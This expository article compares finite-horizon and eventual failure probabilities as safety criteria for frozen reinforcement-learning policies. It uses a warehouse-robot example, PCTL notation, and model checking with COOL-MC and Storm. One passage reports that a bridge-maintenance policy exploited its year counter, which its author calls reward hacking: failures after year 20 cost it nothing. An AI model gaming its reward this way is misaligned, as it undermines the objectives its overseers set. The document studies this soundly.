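# Finite-horizon and eventual reachability as safety criteria for frozen reinforcement-learning policies

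## The policy under test and the two probabilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, guided by a numerical reward. It produces a policy, a rule that turns an observed situation into an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical parameters called weights. Training changes these weights. A frozen policy is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change during testing or use.

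Some situations count as failures, such as a warehouse robot hitting a shelf or a car leaving its lane. While a policy is still learning, its probability of failure can change, so it has no single value. For a frozen policy in a fixed environment, researchers use two probabilities as safety criteria: the probability that the system reaches a failure within a fixed number of steps, and the probability that it ever reaches one if the process keeps running. The same policy can be safe by one criterion and unsafe by the other.

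Both questions concern whole sequences of events. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise methods, which check whether the network picks a bad action in a given state, from multi-step methods, which follow the policy and its environment over a finite or infinite horizon. Step-wise checking is more mature, and only three of the tools in their comparison table work over several steps. But they point out that a policy can pass the check at every step and still violate safety because errors compound over a long run.

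### Environment, policy and Markov chain

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The Markov assumption is that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Training also needs a reward for each step, but the probability of reaching a failure under a given policy does not depend on rewards. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines the MDP using only states, actions and transitions.

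A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state $s$ a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ for each action $a$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, and a stochastic policy may spread it over several. The same frozen network can serve as either, so a tester has to specify the rule for picking actions along with the weights. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained a network on a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. They found that the probability of the player ever colliding with an object was 0.0 when the policy always took the network's most probable action, and 1.0 when it drew actions at random from the network's distribution.

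The policy must also be stationary, meaning that its choice, or distribution over choices, depends only on the current state and not on the time or the past. A frozen policy is not necessarily stationary, because a network with fixed weights may carry a memory of earlier observations or take a clock reading as an input. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that received the remaining time as an input and learned to jump forward just before the time limit to gain distance. Even with fixed weights, this agent could act differently in the same posture depending on the time remaining.

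The standard repair is to include the clock, or the memory, in the state, which makes the policy stationary on the enlarged set of states. A theorem in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) suggests that leaving the clock out and treating the policy as stationary can cause large errors. The paper studies how to reach a target while keeping the risk of hitting an obstacle below a set level. In this setting, policies that may depend on time can beat stationary ones in the probability of reaching the target by a margin arbitrarily close to one. The proof uses a three-state example built for the purpose, so it does not show that the gap is large in ordinary tasks, but it does rule out any general guarantee that the gap is small.

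Once a stationary policy is in place, nothing remains for anyone to decide, and the MDP turns into a plain random process on states, the induced Markov chain. Its transition probabilities average the environment's over the policy's choices:

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

In a small example by Gross and Spieker, the action "up" leads from one state to its neighbour with probability 0.2, and the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, so the induced chain makes that move with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The rest of the analysis depends on the network only through these probabilities.

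The last part of the setup is the unsafe set, the states that count as failures. By convention, the chain never leaves an unsafe state once it has entered one, which records that a failure has happened. This does not change the probability of reaching the unsafe set, which depends only on the first arrival, but it discards information about how often or how badly the system fails afterwards. Real systems and simulators often continue after a failure. In the experiments of *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), breaking a safety constraint does not reset the simulator, and the run continues until the environment ends it.

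### Two policies for a warehouse robot

A robot starts in state S. With probability 0.6 it goes to work, which means that it enters state W1, and with probability 0.4 it drives to its dock, D, and stays there for good. Work alternates between two stages. W1 always leads to W2, and from W2 the robot normally returns to W1 for another round. The unsafe set has one member, U, a collision. Two frozen policies, A and B, differ only in what follows W2:

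| From W2 to | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| W1 (another round) | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| D (docked for good) | 0.002 | 0 |
| U (collision) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These are probabilities of the induced chain, which combines the policy's choices with the environment's randomness. Both policies carry a one-in-a-thousand risk on each pass through W2. Under policy A, the robot also has a small chance of retiring to its dock on each pass, but under policy B it never docks once it has begun to work.

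To pass the warehouse's safety test, the probability of a collision within 100 steps must be at most 5%. One step is one transition of the chain.

### Within H steps, and ever

Write $X_t$ for the state of the chain after $t$ steps, and let $T$ be the first time at which $X_t$ is unsafe, with $T=\infty$ if that never happens. For a chain that starts in state $s$, the finite-horizon probability and the eventual probability are

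$$h_H(s) = \Pr(T \le H \mid X_0 = s), \qquad h_\infty(s) = \Pr(T < \infty \mid X_0 = s).$$

The first is the probability of reaching the unsafe set within $H$ steps, and the second is the probability of ever reaching it. Cano Córdoba covers both with a single definition that allows either a whole number of steps or infinitely many, and calls them bounded and unbounded reachability. Subtracting either probability from one gives the probability of avoiding the unsafe set over the same horizon.

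The relation between the two follows from splitting the event by the time of first arrival. A run can arrive for the first time only once, so the probabilities of the separate arrival times add up:

$$h_H(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \Pr(T = t \mid X_0 = s).$$

Raising $H$ by one adds one more term, and no term is negative. So $h_H(s)$ never falls as $H$ grows. It also cannot exceed 1, and a sequence that never falls and has a ceiling converges. Its limit is the sum over all finite arrival times, which is the probability that $T$ is finite:

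$$\lim_{H\to\infty} h_H(s) = h_\infty(s).$$

It follows that $h_H(s) \le h_\infty(s)$ for every horizon $H$. With the threshold held at 5%, a policy that passes the eventual test therefore passes every finite-horizon test, and a policy that fails at any finite horizon also fails the eventual test. A policy that passes at 100 steps may still fail the eventual test, because the limit relation does not determine how fast $h_H(s)$ increases with $H$, and the eventual probability could be anywhere from the 100-step value up to 1.

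The two probabilities can differ widely, as the warehouse policies show. Starting from S, policy A has a collision probability of 2.7% within 100 steps and 20% eventually. Policy B has 2.9% within 100 steps and 60% eventually. The 100-step figures come from moving the probabilities through the chain one step at a time, and the eventual ones come from the chain's graph and a few linear equations. Both policies pass the warehouse's 5% test, but both would fail if the manager applied the same limit to the eventual probability. Their 100-step probabilities are nearly equal, yet a collision is eventually three times as likely under B as under A. Under either policy, more than half of all runs are still moving between W1 and W2 at step 100, and all of these count as safe in the test.

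When the set to be reached is a goal, a short horizon makes a policy look worse than its eventual behaviour. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) studies trained policies in deterministic grid worlds. Each state in the induced chain has exactly one successor, so every start either reaches the goal or ends in a loop or a standstill elsewhere. The reported success rates count only the starts that reach the goal within the rollout horizon, which is 16 steps on the open 8 × 8 grid, so a start that would arrive on step 17 counts as a failure. If the set is unsafe, a short horizon makes the policy look better instead, because late collisions are not counted.

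The eventual probability is not always more informative than the finite-horizon one. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models the progress of AI agents towards a safety violation as a Markov chain over levels of risk. In that chain, every non-violation state eventually leads to a violation with probability 1, so the eventual probability cannot distinguish a mild state from a critical one. The probability of a violation within five steps does differ, at 46.3% from the mild state and 29.5% from the critical one. One would expect the critical state to have the higher probability, and within each kind of task the higher risk level does. *SafetyDrift* attributes the reversal partly to pooling the tasks, because mild states occur disproportionately in research and communication tasks, where every recorded run ended in a violation. A finite horizon can therefore show differences that the eventual probability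 does not, provided that the states of the chain describe the situation well enough.

### The same tests in temporal logic

Computer scientists who verify such systems write these criteria in probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, a formal language for stating properties of Markov chains. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, credits its syntax to Hansson and Jonsson's work of 1994. The main operator of the language attaches a threshold to a condition on paths, and the resulting formula is either true or false of a state. With $F$ for "eventually" (many authors draw a diamond, $\Diamond$, instead), the warehouse's test and its unlimited counterpart are

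$$P_{\le 0.05}\,(F^{\le 100}\ \text{unsafe}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\le 0.05}\,(F\ \text{unsafe}).$$

The first uses the bounded "eventually" and the second uses the unbounded one. Authors often drop the threshold and write only the probability. For example, *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) uses $P(F_{\le 100}\,\text{collision})$ for the probability of a collision within the first 100 time steps.

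Small differences in the notation are easy to overlook. In Gross and Spieker's table of results, the collision probability for Crazy Climber is unbounded, while the one for Avoidance, a game in which an agent must keep clear of two moving obstacles, covers fewer than 100 steps and is 0.84. These are different kinds of probability, but only a subscript marks the difference. That subscript is also a strict "less than 100", where the 2022 paper has "at most 100". The distinction doesn't affect the warehouse result, because the robot can enter U only on odd-numbered steps, so including step 100 adds nothing to the probability.

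Papers also differ in whether they set a minimum probability of safety or a maximum probability of failure. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, pair a safety property with a minimum probability of satisfying it within $n$ steps, where $n$ may be infinite. In this form, the warehouse's 5% limit on the probability of collision becomes a 95% minimum probability of staying safe. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shielding, which means overriding a learning agent's actions when they threaten safety, uses the set of states from which the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below a chosen $\varepsilon$. Policies A and B would both meet Pranger and colleagues' form of objective with a 95% minimum over 100 steps, but under either policy the starting state S would fall outside RECREG's set for $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

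### Tasks that end and runs that someone stops watching

Whether the gap between the two probabilities matters in practice depends on what happens at step $H$. An episodic task has its own final state, such as a finished delivery or the end of a match. A continuing process has no final state, so step $H$ is only the point at which the evaluator stops observing it.

Reinforcement-learning software long blurred this difference. Older versions of Gym, a library of training environments, returned a single signal when an episode ended, whereas its successor, Gymnasium, returns two. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* uses "termination" for an ending that is part of the environment's definition, such as success, failure or a robot's fall, and "truncation" for a stop imposed from outside. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that people impose such stops because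 an agent might otherwise wander in circles forever.

Reaching a time limit is a genuine termination only if the deadline is part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the agent's input must then include the remaining time, because otherwise the Markov assumption fails. If a task always ends by step $N$, no failure can occur later, so $h_N(s) = h_\infty(s)$ and the two criteria agree for any horizon of at least $N$ steps. Other episodic tasks have no fixed end time. In the version of the game Freeway that Gross and Spieker use, an episode lasts until a chicken is hit by a car or gets across the road, so no particular number of steps is a natural cut-off. They report a probability of 0.7 that their trained policy gets the chicken across, with no limit on the number of steps.

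Simulated walking tasks have an externally imposed time limit. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), two common simulators stop these tasks after 1,000 steps by default. HalfCheetah runs end only at the time limit, while Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid runs also end if the walker falls. If falling is the unsafe event, the share of test runs that end in a fall estimates $h_{1000}$. A walker that is still upright at step 1,000 has not reached an end state and could fall at step 1,001.

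Researchers have recognised the corresponding error in training for years. An agent learns partly from its own estimate of future reward, a technique called bootstrapping. The 2017 version of *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* calls it a common mistake to treat an external time-out as an ending in the environment, because the agent then learns to expect no reward after that point. The remedy is to keep bootstrapping at time-outs and stop only at true terminal states. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements from this remedy, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes it as standard practice for its class of algorithms. A tester who computes $h_{100}$ for a continuing process and presents it as the policy's probability of failure makes the same mistake about risk, by assuming that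 no failure can occur after step 100.

The warehouse robot's loop between W1 and W2 has no deadline, so on the description given so far, the 100-step limit is a truncation. If staff instead returned the robot to S after every 100 steps, wherever it was, each 100-step shift would be a separate episode, and 2.7% would be the correct collision probability for one shift under policy A. The sequence of shifts would still be a continuing process, but docking would no longer be permanent, because the robot would leave the dock at the start of the next shift. Under policy A, the probability of at least one collision would reach about one half after 25 shifts, and the eventual probability would rise from 20% to 1.

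## Building the chain and computing the finite-horizon probability

To compute either probability exactly, a tester needs the whole induced Markov chain, which consists of every state the system can reach under the frozen policy and the probability of every move between those states. For the warehouse robot, a small table and a few sentences describe the chain completely. A trained network has no such table, so a program has to build the chain by running the network on each reachable state.

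### Listing the reachable states

The program starts with a list of the initial states. It removes a state from the list and runs the frozen policy on it to get the chosen action or, if the policy is stochastic, the probability of each action. A model of the environment then gives the possible next states and their probabilities. The program records these transitions and adds any new states to the list. The chain is complete when the list is empty, which always happens if the environment has finitely many states, because no state enters the list twice.

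For the warehouse robot, the program starts at S and finds W1 and D. W1 leads to W2, which leads to U, back to W1 and, under policy A only, to D. D leads only to itself, and the program does not expand U because the chain never leaves it. The list is empty after five states. Policy A has eight transitions and policy B has seven.

To build the chain, the program needs every possible successor of a state and its exact probability, but a simulator usually returns only one random successor at a time. Researchers therefore write the environment in a modelling language, most often that of PRISM. PRISM is a model checker, a program that takes a formal description of a system and works out whether, or with what probability, a property holds. A PRISM model consists of variables and commands, and each command pairs a condition on the variables with a set of possible updates and their probabilities.

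The network can remain a black box, because the program only needs its output at individual states. Bounding a network's output over a whole region of inputs is harder, and Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verification calls can grow exponentially in the worst case. Listing states avoids that problem, and the amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of states and very little on the number of layers or neurons.

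### Trained networks in a model checker

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, joined this construction to Storm, another probabilistic model checker. Their tool, also called COOL-MC, trains a policy either in an OpenAI Gym environment or in a simulator derived from the PRISM model. For verification, Storm's model builder calls the network once in each reachable state and expands only the successors of the action that the network picks. They ran it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

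| Benchmark | Full model: states / transitions | Induced chain: states / transitions | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Grid | 271 / 10,144 | 40 / 176 | 0.48 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 / 39,608 | 252 / 507 | about 5 s |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 / 499,712 | 8,193 / 32,772 | 175 s |
| Collision Avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 / 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 / 29,256,683 | 3,106 s |
| Collision Avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 / 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 / 89,198,366 | 6,619 s |

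How much a policy shrinks the model depends on the environment. The taxi policy visits about 3% of the states. In Collision Avoidance, where an agent and two moving obstacles share a grid, nearly every arrangement stays reachable whatever the agent does, so the policy mainly removes transitions. The chain keeps one of the agent's four actions in each state, which leaves about a quarter of the transitions. This reduction let Storm check the induced chain for the 10 × 10 grid in 226 seconds, whereas it ran out of memory on the full model. On the 12 × 12 grid, the tool built the chain but the check failed.

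One benchmark property is a finite-horizon safety probability like the one in the warehouse test. In Smart Grid, a controller balances renewable and non-renewable energy against consumption, and the trained policy has a 0.02 probability of causing a blackout within 1,000 steps.

Later work has mostly extended this construction rather than changed it. In a second *COOL-MC* paper, Gross (2026) applies it to a policy that schedules repairs for three bridges under a shared budget. The full model has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions, because the policy can choose from 63 combinations of repairs. The chain for whether any bridge ever fails has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and took 51 seconds to build and check. The chain for whether any bridge ever falls into poor condition has only 5,174 states, because the program does not expand states that no longer matter for the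 property, and bridges become poor long before they fail.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a medical benchmark small enough to check both the trained policy and the full model. The results for the trained policy fell within the full model's bounds for all policies, which is a useful test of the software. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) compares policies that language models write against such bounds. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends the construction to stochastic policies that run on noisy quantum hardware.

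The model checkers have developed too. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) describes Storm's Python tools and its support for models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) presents a tool specifically for finite-horizon questions.

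All these results are exact only for the model the tester wrote. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the PRISM model Storm uses to check the policy. Gross warns that the bridge model's transition probabilities and deterioration rates are artificial, so the failure probabilities do not describe real bridges.

### How the policy picks its actions

The rule for picking actions can change the answer completely, as the Crazy Climber result of 0.0 for greedy actions and 1.0 for sampled ones showed. It also changes the size of the chain. The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled stochastic policies by always taking the most probable action. Gross and Spieker instead expand every action with a probability above zero, which gives a reduced MDP, and then merge the actions into single transitions by weighting each with the policy's probability for it. They measured what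 this costs on three games:

| Game | Most probable action only: states, time | Sampled actions: states, time |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 123 states, 2.5 s | 496 states, 11 s |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 states, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1,313 s |
| Avoidance | 625 states, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 1,325 s |

In every game, the chain for sampled actions has as many states as the full model because the network gives every action some probability, however small, so the policy no longer prunes any states. Building and checking the full model without the network took at most two seconds, so nearly all the time in the right-hand column comes from incorporating the policy into the chain.

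The greedy chain takes less computation, but it is not always a safe approximation. The two methods gave the same probabilities in Freeway (0.7) and Avoidance (0.84), but different ones in Crazy Climber. Even very improbable actions add transitions to the graph, and the eventual probability is especially sensitive to those transitions.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state also depends on when the policy draws its random numbers. In the three-state example in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, the policy can either stay at the start or take an action that leaves with probability 0.1 per step. A fraction β of those departures end at the obstacle. If the policy chooses the leaving action with probability η > 0, drawn afresh at every step, it eventually leaves, however small η is, so it hits the obstacle with probability β. If it draws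 only once, at the first step, and repeats that choice forever, the probability is ηβ. With β = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the probability is 50% with fresh draws and 0.5% with a single draw.

The policy also includes the software around the network. In Gross's bridge model, if the network picks a combination of repairs that exceeds the remaining budget, the simulator substitutes the first affordable combination in lexicographic order. A tester who omitted this rule would be checking a different policy from the one in use.

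### Clocks and memory

A policy that chooses an action at random once and then repeats it is not stationary, because its later actions depend on that first choice. The state must therefore include the choice, so "at the start, having chosen to leave" and "at the start, having chosen to stay" are two different states. If a policy depends on the time step, the state must include that too.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes a problem in which an agent begins in a safe state and can either stay there or jump into a trap with no exit. The jump earns a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap carries a penalty of 1. If the episode lasts 100 steps and the agent can see the remaining time, its best policy is to stay for 99 steps and then jump. If the trap counts as unsafe, this policy's probability of failure is 0 within 99 steps and 1 within 100.

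Now suppose a tester ignores the clock and notes only that the agent jumps on one visit in a hundred. The resulting chain jumps with probability 0.01 at every step, which matches the agent's average behaviour in the safe state. But it gives a failure probability of 39.5% within 50 steps, where the true figure is 0%, and 63.4% within 100 steps, where the true figure is 100%.

In a driving example from the same paper, the remaining time affects risk more gradually. A car in a slow queue can overtake, with a 10% chance of a collision each time. An agent that observes the remaining time changes how often it overtakes as the deadline approaches, so the probability of a collision from a given place in the queue depends on when the car gets there.

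The repaired state is a pair of the original state and the clock reading. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a stack of copies of the environment, one per time step, where each action moves the agent to the next copy. A limit of 100 steps can therefore multiply the number of states by up to 100. The tester should look for clocks in the software as well as in the network. For example, according to the Farama Foundation, Gymnasium includes a wrapper that adds the current time step to the agent's observations. A policy trained with this wrapper needs the clock in its chain.

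Memory of past observations can add even more states. If the policy uses the last three observations and there are 50 possible ones, the memory alone can multiply the number of states by up to 125,000. Some networks instead carry forward a vector of real numbers, which may never take the same value twice, so the program may never run out of new states. COOL-MC and the method of Gross and Spieker require memoryless policies and discrete states and actions.

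A policy that observes only part of the state causes no such difficulty if it has no memory. The program keeps the full states in the chain and gives the policy only the part it can observe. Gross uses this to test how much information the bridge policy needs. When the policy received the first bridge's condition in three grades instead of ten, the failure probability fell from 3.547% to 3.542%.

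### The recursion

With the chain in hand, the finite-horizon probability takes only repeated averaging. With no steps left, the system has failed if its state is already unsafe, and otherwise it has not. With $k+1$ steps left, it makes one move and then has $k$ steps left from wherever it lands:

$$h_0(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad h_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,h_k(s').$$

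Because the chain never leaves an unsafe state, the same formula holds there and keeps the value at 1.

The first few rounds for policy A show how the risk works its way back to the start:

| Steps left | W2 | W1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001997 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.001997 | 0.001997 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.002991 | 0.001997 | 0.001198 |

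The value for W2 with three steps left, for example, is 0.001 for an immediate collision plus 0.997 × 0.001 for a return to W1 followed by a collision on the next pass. The dock's value is always 0.

If the probabilities $h_k(s)$ form a column vector $h_k$, and the transition probabilities form a matrix $P_\pi$ with one row per state, each round is a single multiplication:

$$h_{k+1} = P_\pi h_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_H = P_\pi^{\,H}\, h_0.$$

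One pass gives the probability for every starting state and every horizon up to $H$. If the starting state is random, the tester averages $h_H$ over its distribution. In the bridge model, each bridge starts at one of three good ratings with equal probability, which makes 27 equally likely starting states.

Each round needs one multiplication per transition, so the total is $H$ times the number of transitions. For the 10 × 10 Collision Avoidance chain, 100 steps would take about 2.9 billion multiplications, which is little for a modern processor. The program only needs to store the chain, the current vector and the next one. Gross and colleagues found that building the chain took far longer than checking it.

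For very long horizons, the program can square the matrix repeatedly instead. Twenty squarings reach more than a million steps. This helps only for small chains, because most entries of a transition matrix are zero and squaring tends to fill them in. A full matrix for a million states would have a trillion entries.

The recursion can also handle a policy that takes a clock as input without storing the enlarged chain. The program computes a separate matrix for each time step by querying the policy with that clock reading, then multiplies the vector by the matrices from the last step to the first. This saves memory, but the program must still evaluate the network for every state at every time step.

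We can also work forwards, starting with all the probability on S and moving it along the arrows one step at a time. This gives the answer for a single starting state and shows where the runs are at the horizon. At step 100, 51.8% of policy A's runs are in W2, 45.5% are in the dock and 2.7% have ended in a collision. Under policy B, 57.1% are in W2, 40% are in the dock and 2.9% have collided.

The warehouse chain is simple enough for a formula. A robot that goes to work reaches W2 for the first time at step 2, so the first possible collision is at step 3. Another chance follows every two steps, and the last one before the horizon is at step 99, which makes 49 chances. Under policy B the robot can leave the loop only by colliding, so

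$$h_{100}(S) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.999^{49}) \approx 2.87\%.$$

Under policy A it leaves the loop with probability 0.003 on each pass, and a third of those departures are collisions:

$$h_{100}(S) = 0.6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - 0.997^{49}) = 0.2\,(1 - 0.997^{49}) \approx 2.74\%.$$

The small gap between the two figures comes entirely from robots that dock under policy A and so miss some of their 49 chances.

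### Time limits and resets

A time limit forces the tester to decide what happens in the chain when the limit arrives. If the tester marks the last state of a truncated episode as terminal, the program will compute a finite-horizon probability even when the question has no time limit. In the warehouse, with a limit of 100 steps, the eventual probability of a collision depends on that decision as follows:

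| At step 100 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends for good | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| The robot carries on | 20% | 60% |
| The robot returns to S | 100% | 100% |

In Gross's bridge study, every run ends for good when the model's year counter reaches 20. The results table reports 3.55% for an unbounded property, that any bridge ever fails. Because of the counter, this is the probability of a failure within 20 years, which matches the description in the paper's abstract. Someone who read only the formula could take it for the probability of a failure with no time limit.

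The policy in that study had also learned to use the counter. Gross changed only the year shown to the policy, so that it was always one of the last four. The failure probability over the 20 years rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. Gross interprets this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits a flaw in its reward, which is reduced by repairs but not by a bridge failure after year 20. The result comes from one policy, trained with one random seed on invented deterioration rates, so it shows that the effect can occur but is little evidence of its usual size.

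The agent in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that learned to jump just before the time limit is a similar case. It controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and would usually have fallen if the simulation had continued past 300 steps. Another agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps but with bootstrapping at the cut-off, learned to hop for at least a million steps. A policy trained with a short time limit therefore does not necessarily fail soon after that limit, but a test that stops at the same limit cannot show whether it would.

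In the third row of the table, the robot returns to S after every 100 steps. The reset depends on the clock, so the full chain has to include it and grows from 5 states to 200. There is a shorter way to the answer. Every episode starts in S, and neither policy carries anything over from one episode to the next, so the probability of at least one collision in $n$ episodes is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - h_{100}(S)\bigr)^n.$$

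For 50 episodes, this gives a collision probability of 75% for policy A and 77% for policy B, compared with 20% and 55% for a single uninterrupted run of the same 5,000 steps. Resetting raises both probabilities because docking is no longer permanent. The increase is larger for policy A because its main advantage is that its robots eventually retire. As the number of episodes grows, both probabilities approach 1 because the risk in each episode is positive and constant. The first collision occurs after an average of about 37 episodes under A and 35 under B.

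The formula fails if the reset does not restore the starting state. Suppose the owner of the three bridges keeps the policy after year 20 and sets its year counter back to 0. This does not make the bridges new, and if the policy scheduled too little maintenance in the final years, the next 20 years begin from a worse state than the first 20. Computing the probability of failure in that second period requires a chain that starts with the worn bridges.

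### Discounting as a random horizon

Reinforcement learning has its own way of handling long runs. Most algorithms multiply a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The same weighting applied to failures gives the discounted reachability probability

$$d_\gamma(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(T = t \mid X_0 = s).$$

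The weights have a concrete meaning. Imagine that after every step someone switches the process off with probability $1-\gamma$, independently of everything else. The switch-off time $N$ then has a geometric distribution with a mean of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the probability that it falls after step $t$ is $\gamma^t$. So $d_\gamma(s)$ is the probability that the system fails before the switch-off, $\Pr(T < N)$. It is a finite-horizon probability with a random horizon, or equivalently a weighted average of $h_H(s)$ over all horizons:

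$$d_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{H=0}^{\infty} \gamma^H h_H(s).$$

An agent that receives a reward of −1 for a collision, and nothing else, learns to minimise exactly this quantity. The usual discount factor is close to 0.99, which was the value for the bridge policy and for all the policies in the 2022 COOL-MC paper. It corresponds to an average horizon of 100 steps. The sum for the warehouse is a geometric series with one term for each chance of a collision:

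$$d_\gamma(S) = \frac{0.0006\,\gamma^3}{1 - q\,\gamma^2}, \qquad q = 0.997 \text{ for A and } 0.999 \text{ for B.}$$

| Discount factor | Average horizon | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 18.7% | 50.0% |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | unlimited | 20% | 60% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the policies look nearly as similar as they do in the 100-step test, and both would pass a 5% threshold. The sum runs over infinitely many steps, but the long run contributes almost nothing to it, because a collision at step 1,001 has a weight of about 0.00004.

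In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this random horizon an explicit setting in a method for judging humanoid robots. Their safety signal is a number that is positive when the robot is in an unsafe state. They define the value of a state as the highest signal that ever follows under a given policy, so a positive value means the robot will fail at some point. They train a network on recorded runs to predict this value. Each training target takes the highest signal over a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution with mean $1/(1-\lambda)$, and sometimes also includes the network's own estimate for later steps.

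If the signal is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, the average of the highest signal over the random window is exactly $d_\lambda$, the discounted probability with discount factor $\lambda$. In their convergence proof, Chen and colleagues show that the value they compute lies between this average and the undiscounted value, and that these two bounds meet as $\lambda$ approaches 1. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the setting they use most, the corresponding bounds for the warehouse are far apart, at 2.5% and 20% for policy A and 2.8% and 60% for policy B.

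In simulation, the longer horizon helped a lot. For a humanoid walking on flat ground, the network wrongly classed as safe 0.21% of the states that led to a failure when λ was 0.99, and 32% when λ was 0.5, an average of two steps. An older discounted method that looks one step ahead at a time reached 49%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to information spreading slowly from one state to the next. On a real robot, the pattern was less clear. A λ of 0.5 gave the best warnings in the balance task, which relied on noisy sensors, while 0.99 did best in a task where the robot had to avoid thrown balls.

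They conclude that the average horizon should match the usual time to failure. By that rule, a discount factor of 0.99 is far too low for the warehouse. Policy B's runs that end in a collision take about 2,000 steps on average to reach it, which requires a discount factor of 0.9995. Even with that factor, the discounted probability of collision is 30%, half the eventual probability.

The recorded runs in the humanoid study are finite as well. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot safe at the end of a run stays safe, and they acknowledge that this can bias the labels they use to score their method. If a robot would have fallen just after the recording stopped, it still counts as safe in the scoring, whatever the value of λ.

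## Computing the eventual probability by graph analysis

The recursion from the previous section approaches the eventual probability as $H$ grows, but a tester cannot tell from its values how close they are to the limit. If the chain has finitely many states, the tester can instead compute the eventual probability without choosing a horizon. Two searches of the chain's graph find the states whose eventual probability is exactly 0 or 1, and a system of linear equations gives the probabilities for the remaining states.

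### Two backward searches

The transition graph consists of the states of the induced chain, with an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ wherever $P_\pi(s,s')$ is positive, whatever its size. The procedure has three steps:

1. Start from the unsafe set and follow the arrows backwards until no new states turn up. This finds every state from which some path leads to a failure. The states that the search does not find form the safe-forever set, where $h_\infty = 0$.
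2. Start from the safe-forever set and follow the arrows backwards again, without passing through unsafe states. This finds every state from which the chain can still escape failure for good. The states that the search does not find have $h_\infty = 1$.
3. Solve a system of linear equations for the remaining states.

In the warehouse, the search from U finds W2, then W1, then S. It never finds D, so D alone is safe forever under both policies. S, W1 and W2 are undecided states, which means they are outside the unsafe set but the chain can reach that set from them.

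Step 2 gives different results for the two policies. Under policy A, S and W2 have arrows into D, and W1 has an arrow into W2, so the search finds all three undecided states. Under policy B, S is the only other state with an arrow into D, and no arrow leads into S. The search therefore misses W1 and W2, so a collision is certain once the robot starts working.

The rule about unsafe states in step 2 matters if the graph still has arrows out of those states. Suppose the tester records that staff put the robot back at S after each collision. Without the rule, the search under policy B would go from D to S, from S to U, and on to W2 and W1. It would wrongly class W2 and W1 as states from which the robot can avoid a collision.

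Each search examines each arrow at most once. For the 10 × 10 Collision Avoidance chain, the two searches together take about 2% as many operations as 100 steps of the recursion.

### Why every run ends in a closed class

Step 2 relies on a claim that needs proof. Under policy B, a path that alternates between W1 and W2 forever never reaches U, so it is not obvious that a collision is certain.

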